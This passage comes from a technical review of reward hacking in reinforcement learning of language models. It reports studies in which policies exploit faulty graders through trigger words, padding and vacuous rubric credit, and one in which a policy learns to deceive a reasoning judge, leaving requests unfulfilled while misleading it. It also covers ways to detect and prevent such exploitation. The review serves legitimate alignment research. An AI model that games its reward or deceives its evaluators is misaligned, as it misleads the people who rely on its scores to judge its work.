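Suppose a policy gets 20% of its answers right. In a large group under a perfect grader, right answers have an advantage of +2 and wrong ones −0.5. If 60% of the responses containing a certain phrase are right, the phrase has a conditional advantage of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1. If only 5% of them are right, it is −0.375, and a grader that rewards the phrase is reinforcing a habit that a perfect grader would discourage.

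The other important factor is how often the policy uses the phrase before training. Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show how the factors combine.

| Trigger phrase | Responses containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
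| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that appeared alongside good arithmetic led to a plateau whether or not they were common. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt's instructions, and the policy learned to repeat those instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and the policy stopped using it and learned normally.

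That last result is a little surprising, because the grader credited every response that contained the phrase. Correct answers may have competed with the phrase, since they earned the same reward. The untrained OLMo got 16% of the sums right, so correct answers were almost three times as common as "let me verify" but only slightly more common than "reason step by". All the phrases in this experiment appeared in at least 5% of responses, so it provides little evidence about triggers that a policy almost never produces.

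The outcome also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the loophole that ruined the other policies had no effect on it. With "Certainly", it plateaued much lower than the base models did.

In another test, the grader rewarded "python" only some of the time. When it did so 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first and then recovered. At 50%, the policy never exploited the loophole. Gupta and Joshi explain this by a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses a perfect grader's rewards, so it doesn't depend on how often the faulty grader rewards "python". A simpler explanation is that a made-up answer earns 0.5 on average when the loophole works half the time, so honest arithmetic earns more as soon as the policy gets more than half of the sums right. If the loophole always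 works, honest arithmetic never earns more.

A grader with a lower error rate can lead to a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues compared a grader that credited near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that credited them on only one side. The one-sided grader made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse policies, especially with OLMo. They suggest that one-sided credit pushed the policy towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

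### Why false negatives mostly correct themselves

A policy usually learns to avoid systematic false negatives, because its right answers earn reward only in a form that the grader accepts. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the grader rejected every answer in English. At first this ruled out nearly all right answers, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words, which made the language detector fail. Both then got better at arithmetic, though later than with a perfect grader. The exact checker counts these answers as correct, but a user who asked in English might not find them acceptable.

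The policy can do this only if the grader accepts some form of the right answer. If the grader rejects every answer in a subject, all rollouts in that subject earn 0 and the policy learns nothing from them.

### Judges that a policy can persuade

Some judges give credit to responses with no content, and policies trained on their scores can converge on such responses. This happened in five of the ten runs in one study that Gupta and Joshi describe. Huang and colleagues' finetuned maths checker failed in a similar way. A more capable judge that reasons before scoring might resist such crude tricks.

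In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested this. They used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly strong model, as the reference judge and treated its scores as the intended reward. It scored about 164,000 responses to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges on these scores. Some judges output a score directly. Others learned to reason before scoring, first by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning.

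Each small judge then supplied the reward for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts. The table compares some of the judges. Agreement is a statistic similar to kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement with the reference judge.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Policies' results under the reference judge |
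|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, direct score | 0.88 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-14B, direct score with a rubric | 0.90 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 0.86 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 0.86 | High scores |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 0.89 | High scores |

A judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of responses didn't predict whether policies would learn to exploit it. Policies learned to exploit even the judge with the highest agreement, which used rubrics written by the reference judge. Judges that gave direct scores failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies trained with them reached the maximum training reward of 9 while the reference judge's scores fell. Using a larger judge only delayed this, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

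Policies trained with the reasoning judges earned rising scores from the reference judge, but the best-scoring policy had learned to deceive it. The policies' scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed steeply. When the researchers inspected roughly 100 of the best-scoring policy's responses, they found that all of them left ordinary requests unfulfilled and added text that misled the judge about what a good response would be. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to warn against this strategy did not help.

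The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the training. When GPT-4.1 graded the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, the policy beat the baseline model's answers about 90% of the time. This placed the policy, which was built on Llama-3.1-8B, above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, also used deception and scored 86% on the technical prompts and 91% on creative writing.

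Part of the explanation may be that the small judges had copied the reference judge's reasoning, including its errors, so a policy that learned to fool them could also fool the reference judge. This can't fully explain why GPT-4.1 misjudged the same responses, but different language models may share weaknesses. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did less well on the benchmark, so learning to fool one judge doesn't always carry over to others.

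The experiment shows that a policy can inflate its evaluation scores as well as its training reward. The training judge, a stronger judge and a public benchmark all indicated a large improvement, and only reading the responses revealed that the scores were misleading. A higher score from a stronger judge is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless human readers or an exact check confirm it.

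### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

A judge may have many flaws, and a policy can exploit only those it stumbles on. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a number called exposure. If a policy generates $N$ responses per training step, produces a certain type of empty or misleading answer with probability $p$, and the judge accepts it with probability $F$, then

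$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,F$$

Exposure is the number of times per step that training initially rewards the flaw. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that makes up 4% of responses and fools the judge 30% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern that fools the judge 90% of the time but makes up only 0.3% of responses has an exposure of 0.7, so the policy should exploit the first pattern sooner.

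Lyu and colleagues tested this on maths problems with 14 known patterns and seven judges. On its own, the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced the patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so they mixed the patterns into a short round of finetuning at different frequencies. Of the 36 main training runs, 12 led to exploitation. The pattern with the highest exposure was the first to take over in all 12, while the pattern with the highest false-positive rate was first in only six.

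This helps explain why a policy in Huang and colleagues' experiments exploited the finetuned checker but not the model it was finetuned from. When Lyu and colleagues started from the same policies, the finetuned checker failed in all three runs on hard problems, while the original failed in one. The finetuned checker graded ordinary answers more accurately, but it had accepted two of the most important patterns on more than 60% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original.

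Exploitation happened only on hard problems. Early in training, the judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to these problems, compared with almost two thirds on easy ones. A response that fools the judge gets a larger advantage when the judge rejects most of the others, and on hard problems this advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy ones.

Exposure predicts only the first flaw that a policy exploits. In several runs, the policy later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often. Lyu and colleagues tried blocking the first pattern with a rule in two runs, but the policy exploited another pattern instead, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before. The method also requires a list of possible flaws, so it can't predict a strategy nobody has thought of, such as the one that deceived the reference judge at Meta.

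Predicting when exploitation will begin also requires information about the training set-up. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied coding tasks with two known loopholes and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit one. A policy that cheated more often before training didn't necessarily reach onset sooner. The learning rate, problem order and number of rollouts per prompt all affected the timing, which also varied between runs with identical settings.

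Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict training in eight set-ups with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its error for the median onset of cheating averaged 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each set-up. They then used the simulator to choose an order of problems that let the policy train for almost twice as long before cheating became dominant. The result is consistent with Lyu and colleagues', because exposure ranks flaws within one set-up while the simulator compares set-ups.

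An audit can also look for errors in how a grader ranks responses. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. The program was simple enough that the researchers could calculate exactly which features of a request determined each decision, so they could score every explanation without error.

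One faulty grader checked whether the features named in an explanation were enough to settle the decision but didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to list seven or eight features where three might have been enough. Its training reward reached 0.94 on held-out cases, while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact grader raised the true score to 0.87.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two explanations and whether its scores were too high or too low overall. These measures, together with a short pilot run, predicted the kind of failure that followed but not its size. Training against the grader that ignored irrelevant features caused a drop of 0.22 in the original set-up but only 0.02 to 0.10 in ten repeats with other software, models and settings. Training against a language-model judge that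 passed the audit did no measurable harm, but the researchers tried this only once.

### Hardening the judge or checking it occasionally

One remedy is to train the judge on the responses that fool it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, this cut the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it on two datasets. However, a new search found other meaningless additions that fooled these judges 9% to 31% of the time. A stronger policy, or one trained for longer, might find them too.

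Reward models can benefit from similar treatment. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained with hardened reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and that a language-model judge preferred their answers. Policies can learn to fool judges, so the preference would be more convincing if people had confirmed it.

Another option is to restrain the policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter judge on grade-school maths. Without restraint, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy on the test problems peaked early. Either a KL penalty or a penalty on large gradients prevented most of this. A weak judge with the gradient penalty worked as well as a stronger one without it. The KL penalty didn't help in the Meta and Yale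 experiments, which used open-ended tasks and different judges, so its success on maths problems may not carry over to other settings.

If an exact but expensive checker exists, developers can use it for some of the training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that when they used one every ten steps, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. With "python" as the trigger, training still collapsed at that rate, and they had to use the exact checker every second step to prevent it.

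The policies usually kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty grader then credited every response, giving them all an advantage of zero, so only the exact checks still provided a training signal. Exact checks work for arithmetic, but open-ended tasks have none, and the available substitutes are human graders or a stronger judge that the policy may also learn to fool.

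### Does the kind of error matter more than the rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the harm from a grading error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. Egashira and colleagues' results strongly support this. A grader that randomly credited half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen's score by about 3 points, while one that credited a single word lowered it by 85, even though that grader made few mistakes at the start.

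Error rates still matter. The "python" loophole destroyed accuracy when it always worked but had almost no effect when it worked half the time. Exposure is also a product of two rates, both specific to one flaw and one policy. The average error rate before training is misleading because it mixes harmless errors with dangerous ones and doesn't show which will spread.

Gupta and Joshi add that, among errors of the same kind, the error rate determines how much harm they do, and that random errors can lower final accuracy when training is short or uses a KL penalty. In one study they cite, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than before training, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. Arunkumar and colleagues found even clearer evidence that random errors shouldn't be dismissed. When their grader misread each feature with 15% probability, the policy's true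 score fell to about 0.66, roughly as low as with the grader that the policy learned to exploit. When the probability was 5%, the score rose to 0.82.

The best-controlled evidence for the review's conclusion comes from errors that researchers built into graders for simple sums. Real graders can behave differently; the false positives from the weak test suites that Zhang studied, for example, did not spread during training. The studies also differ too much in models and training budgets for Gupta and Joshi to compare effect sizes, so they compare only the type of outcome. Youden's J gives a formula for how random errors slow learning, but Gupta and Joshi found no equivalent theory for errors that the policy can learn to trigger in GRPO.

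## What policies learn from rubric rewards

A policy trained on a rubric can raise its score by writing better answers, by triggering the judge's mistakes, or by satisfying a rubric that leaves out part of what matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of stronger judges to tell these apart on open-ended questions.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

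Mahmoud's team at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs more to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's answers at regular intervals, but training never used its grades.

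To choose the two judges, the researchers had several candidates grade the untrained model's answers and compared their verdicts with the panel's majority. The table shows four candidates' mistakes as percentages of all verdicts.

| Judge | Medicine, wrongly credited | Medicine, wrongly refused | Science, wrongly credited | Science, wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
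| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

These percentages understate how often the weak judge's credits are wrong. The panel gave the untrained model's medical answers about 29% of the available points. If the answers also met about 29% of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini credited 29 − 6.8 + 10.3 = 32.5% of the criteria, and nearly a third of those credits were wrong. Under the same assumption, about 16% of GPT-OSS-120B's credits were wrong.

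### The exploitation rate

During training, the question is whether the policy deserves the credit it newly earns. Every 25 steps, the training judge and the panel graded the policy's answers to the same 300 test prompts. For a criterion $k$ with weight $w_k$, let $n_k$ be 1 if the training judge gives credit now but did not 25 steps earlier, and let $u_k$ be 1 if all three panel members refuse credit. The exploitation rate is then

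$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, n_k\, u_k}{\sum_k w_k\, n_k}$$

Suppose the policy has newly earned credit on four criteria worth 5, 5, 3 and 2 points, and the whole panel rejects one 5-point criterion and the 2-point criterion. The exploitation rate is then 7/15, or 47%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The strong judge's rate in medicine is roughly what one would expect from its mistakes before training, so the policy doesn't seem to have learned to trigger those mistakes more often, though it clearly learned to do so with the weak judge. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters behaved the same way, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points.

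The policy trained with the weak judge still improved at first. The panel's score for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then fell to 0.36 by step 450 while the training reward kept rising. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The exploitation rate is the share of credits that are undeserved, so it rises when deserved credits become rarer, even if undeserved ones don't become more common. Part of the rise in this rate may therefore reflect a shortage of criteria that the policy could still learn to meet properly.

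The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B scored within the same range, with 80.2 and 80.1 in the two subjects, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. When the panel overrules GPT-OSS-120B, the panel may sometimes be wrong, so some of the 15% to 21% may not be exploitation. Panel error is a less likely explanation for the rise under GPT-4o-mini, because the HealthBench score fell too.

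### What the judges credited by mistake

The four runs produced 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described why each one happened, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. The examples in this table are invented.

| Mistake | Share | What the criterion requires | What the answer offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Tells the patient to measure blood pressure in the morning and in the evening | "Check your blood pressure every morning." |
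| Credit for implied content | 34.6% | States that the patient must not drive after the procedure | "The sedative can make you drowsy for several hours." |
| Credit for a loose match in topic | 29.4% | States that antibiotics do not work against viruses | "Always use antibiotics responsibly." |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The grading instructions already told the judge to refuse credit unless the answer met every part of a criterion, so repeating this more firmly probably won't help much. The stable mix also suggests that the policy just wrote more text that came close to meeting the criteria, and did not converge on a single trick. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, by contrast, the policy converged on the word "python".

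Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested how much a judge's credit depends on whether the answer contains the required content. They call points that an answer earns on a criterion without containing what it requires "vacuous credit". In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent, and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it full credit.

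For the test, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training. GPT-5.5 deleted everything that satisfied the criterion and left the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of the criteria it had originally credited, and GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and kept the required content, the two judges gave credit for 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content therefore lowered the share of criteria still credited by only 11 to 25 percentage points more than deleting generic statements did. Some of the original answers may never have contained the required content, and the deletions may have left hints behind, so these figures aren't error rates for ordinary answers. They do show that credit can depend only weakly on the content a criterion requires. In training, an answer that asks for the patient's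 location would often get no more points for it than one that only mentions regions.

### Biases planted in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to say which one a policy exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one known bias at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B with the reward

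$$r = q + 0.5\,b$$

where $q$ is an ordinary rubric score from Qwen3.5-27B, and $b$ is 1 if the answer has a certain feature and 0 otherwise. The feature was the use of specific words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular format. Each bias had one run on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and one on HealthBench.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare for the policy to find. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was among good and bad answers in the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means it was more common among good ones. The last column gives the final score on a benchmark for the same kind of task. After training without a bias, the scores were 33.3 for VerInstruct and 47.4 for HealthBench, compared with 31.7 and 42.8 for the untrained model.

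| Training data | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

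Features that accompanied good answers spread sooner, presumably because training reinforced both together. Self-praise took longest to spread and did the most damage, leaving the policy well below the untrained model on both benchmarks. This fits the arithmetic results, where rewarding a habit that accompanied bad answers was worse than rewarding one that accompanied good answers. Six runs is a small sample, but it is enough to show that a 400-step pilot run can miss the most harmful bias.

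A general benchmark can also miss this problem. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy from the VerInstruct run scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 before training. Wang's team suspects that the model grading the benchmark also rewards some of these habits.

Looking at the training logs worked better. An agent compared early and late answers without being shown how much of the reward came from the bias. It placed the start of exploitation within 16 steps of the reference value in five runs and 82 steps too late in the sixth. Simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six cases.

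### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign that needs no panel. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers per prompt with the rubric in view. The same policy then calculates how likely it would have been to write each answer without the rubric. If $\ell_{\text{with}}$ and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token in the two cases, the self-internalization gap is

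$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

If the averages are −0.8 and −0.5, for example, the gap is −0.3. A gap close to zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it were given the rubric.

In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint every time, so it never indicated that training should stop. Still, the practical benefit of using the gap was small. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, while stopping at the training reward's peak gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below.

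The measurements also showed that the untrained model could already satisfy most of the rubrics. When it could see the medical rubric, the panel gave it 0.75, about twice the highest score that the policy trained with the weak judge reached without the rubric. Much of what the model had to learn from training was therefore what to include in its answers. So the rubric's content matters a great deal, but the gap measures only how closely the policy follows the rubric, not whether that content is good.

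### A better judge, a worse answer

Judge errors were only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers to medical prompts from the untrained model and the model trained with the strong judge, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

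The panel also rated each answer's qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric. These are the average ratings before and after training:

| Quality | Medical prompts, before | Medical prompts, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
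| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the medical prompts, the answers became more complete and worse in every other respect. They also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

The rubrics encouraged this. Mahmoud's team had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, while only 8.6% concerned errors or things to leave out. The policy's share of the available points for safety disclaimers rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest gain of any category. Its share for constraints, such as not inventing eligibility criteria, fell from 59.4% to 53.0%.

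A rubric can reward padding when it penalizes false statements only once. Suppose a rubric has 100 points, 4 of them for containing no incorrect statements. If the policy adds ten sentences it is unsure about, each with a 20% chance of earning 5 points, it gains 10 points on average and loses at most 4, however many of the sentences are false. An answer key that gives no credit for "I don't know" creates the same incentive to guess.

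The longer answers contained more wrong claims, but the share of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with how many of the content-rewarding criteria an answer met. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mostly because it made more claims.

This matters for the panel's preference, because the judges grading without a rubric were instructed to count false claims. An answer with five or more was to get the lowest mark for factual correctness, regardless of its length, and a long list with several errors was to score lower than a short, accurate answer. So the "rubric-free" judges were effectively applying a second rubric that favours short answers, and other instructions might have led to a smaller gap. All the judges were models, so it is unknown how many patients or doctors would have agreed.

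On HealthBench, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and the trained model met more of the physicians' criteria than the untrained one. About 22.5% of the weight in those criteria concerns errors and things to avoid. Whether training made the model worse therefore depends on the prompts and how the responses are graded, but the responses became less concise on both sets of prompts.

A better judge reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Upgrading the judge removed more than half of the loss in medicine and about four fifths in science. The strong judge's mistakes could explain some of the remaining loss. Finding out how much is due to the rubrics would require changing them, for example by adding penalties, and training again, which Mahmoud and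 colleagues leave for later work.

### Missing and reversed criteria

Gupta and Joshi also distinguish misspecified criteria from wrong verdicts. Omitting a criterion does a different kind of harm from reversing it. Suppose a good answer must meet five equally weighted requirements, including mentioning a drug's main side effect. If the rubric omits this requirement, a complete answer and one that leaves out only the side effect both score 4 out of 4, so training favours neither. If the rubric mistakenly gives credit for *not* mentioning the side effect, the complete answer scores 4 out of 5 and the incomplete one scores 5. With perfect grading, Youden's J for that requirement is 0 when it is omitted and −1 when it is reversed.

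A reversed criterion is therefore worse than a missing one of the same weight, though it is easier to notice when reading the rubric. A missing criterion is also not neutral if the omitted quality conflicts with something the rubric rewards, as conciseness conflicts with completeness in the medical experiment.

### Repairing rubrics before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria by attacking the rubric. An attacker model writes an answer meant to earn full marks despite a serious defect. The judge checks that it does, and another model checks that the defect is real. A repair model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer loses points and a reviewing model approves. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original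 rubric checks only the capital, and the repaired one also checks the location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The original rubrics scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time, and the repaired ones did so 77.1% of the time. Rubrics refined with the method from *Chasing the Tail* reached 74.0%. Writing out the bad answers was important, since just describing possible defects led to 71.7%. The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer than the originals, averaging 4.66 criteria on one benchmark, up from 4.36.

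The gains in training were smaller. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a model compares answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a length-corrected win rate of 28.9% before training. Training raised it to 30.2% with the original rubrics, 31.9% with the *Chasing the Tail* method and 33.6% with the repaired rubrics. Without the length correction, the *Chasing the Tail* method was slightly ahead of the repaired rubrics, at 40.0% to 39.6%. This suggests that the repaired rubrics encouraged less padding, but the experiment didn't compare the training reward with an independent grade, and the team calls its evidence on reward hacking indirect. A repair also covers only the defects that the attacker finds. For example, a criterion about the location of Paris doesn't stop a policy from getting the city's population wrong.

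### Changing the rubric during training

As the policy improves, more criteria stop distinguishing between its answers. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the difficulty of the criteria to the policy. The method samples some answers with the rubric in view and some without it. If all of them meet a criterion, a model makes it stricter, and if none do, the model relaxes it to accept partial progress. When answers meet a criterion only with the rubric in view, a second training signal can teach the policy to meet it without seeing the rubric.

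This raised the average over seven benchmarks from 59.4 with fixed rubrics to 61.9 for Qwen3-4B, and from 64.0 to 66.4 for Qwen3-8B. An earlier method, Online Rubrics, scored 59.5 and 65.4. Some of the gains probably came from the second training signal rather than the changing rubric. The method keeps each criterion's purpose and weight, so it can't add a penalty that the original rubric lacked.

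MetaRubric, Fan and Yoon's remedy, changes both the judging and the rubric. For each criterion, the judge separately scores whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. A small model also tries to answer factual questions using only the policy's answer, and its success adds to the reward. Between training stages, MetaRubric clarifies vague criteria and gives more weight to the types of criteria that the policy often fails.

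On PubMedQA, the benefit over ordinary GRPO looks large, but much of it disappears in a comparison with Dr. GRPO, which changes the update rule instead of the rubric:

| Policy | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

Dr. GRPO may have done well because it doesn't magnify small differences between scores. But Fan and Yoon ran each version only once, so a lead of 0.4 or 1.2 points could easily be chance. Freezing the wording and weights of MetaRubric's rubric lowered its score on the hardest HealthBench questions by 3.2 points, while removing the checks for missing content lowered it by 1.2.

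Training on the final rubric from the beginning barely improved Qwen3-4B, which scored 9.0 on those HealthBench questions, compared with 8.8 without training. Ordinary GRPO with the original rubric reached 10.6, and the full method reached 13.0. Fan and Yoon suggest that the order of the revisions matters because each one addresses the policy's errors at that stage.

### Hiding part of the rubric

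*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the criteria unchanged but ignores a random selection of them at each training step. All rollouts for a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. This is meant to keep a shortcut that satisfies one criterion from being rewarded every time.

Criterion dropout does not lower the average reward for such a shortcut relative to other behaviour. Suppose one answer leads its group by a single 5-point criterion and another leads by five 1-point criteria. If each criterion drops out independently with 50% probability, both keep an average lead of 2.5 points. The standard deviation is 2.5 points for the first lead but only 1.1 for the second, because the second is spread over five criteria. Dropout therefore makes the training signal noisier for narrow advantages than for broad ones, which should slow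 exploitation without removing the incentive for it.

The results fit this description. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows the policy's scores from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on HealthBench-Hard and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
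|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the best score, but it reduced the decline that followed. With half of the criteria dropped, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its best checkpoint would have produced a better policy than continuing with dropout, provided the developers could have a stronger judge grade the policy every 20 steps to find that checkpoint. Without dropout, every science answer late in training reached the length limit.

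Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria require the same thing and each is dropped independently half the time, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout, which groups similar criteria and drops them together, further improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects and at every model size. But dropping 60% of the criteria was too much, and left the medical score 0.5 points lower than without dropout. In the *RAR²* experiments, removing criteria at random also lowered the HealthBench score, so the benefit may depend on the judge and the rubrics.

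The same team also tested POW3R, which had slightly outperformed plain rubric rewards in the *RAR²* comparison. In this team's test, its late medical score was 27.0%, lower than with no intervention. Concentrating the reward on the criteria that currently separate the rollouts may speed up both learning and exploitation.

### Comparing answers in pairs

A judge can compare two answers instead of grading each one separately. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the judge lists how the answers differ and then writes criteria for those differences, following a general guide to what matters. It rates one answer against the other on each criterion, from −2 to 2, and a program calculates the weighted average. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 rollouts would take 120 comparisons, so the method picks one rollout at random and compares the other 15 with it.

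The researchers trained the same model with three kinds of reward and averaged its scores on five benchmarks. The average was 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with separate rubric grades and 71.3 with pairwise comparisons. Most of the gain from comparisons over the reward model came from JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. On the other four benchmarks, the averages were 74.6, 74.4 and 75.6, in the same order, so comparisons led by only about one point.

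Pairwise comparison doesn't prevent exploitation either, since a policy in the Meta and Yale experiments learned to deceive a judge that compared pairs. It also can't correct a fault shared by every answer in the group. If all of them have become three times too long, length no longer distinguishes them, so the comparison does nothing to make the next answers shorter.

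## Training the same tasks with checkable and rubric rewards

Most experiments so far use answer keys for mathematics and rubrics for medicine or general requests, so differences in their results may come from the tasks rather than the graders. A fair comparison would train the same policy on the same prompts and change only the reward. Few experiments do this, and those that come close usually give the rubric-trained policy extra help, such as criteria from a much stronger model.

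### Learning to write by learning to choose

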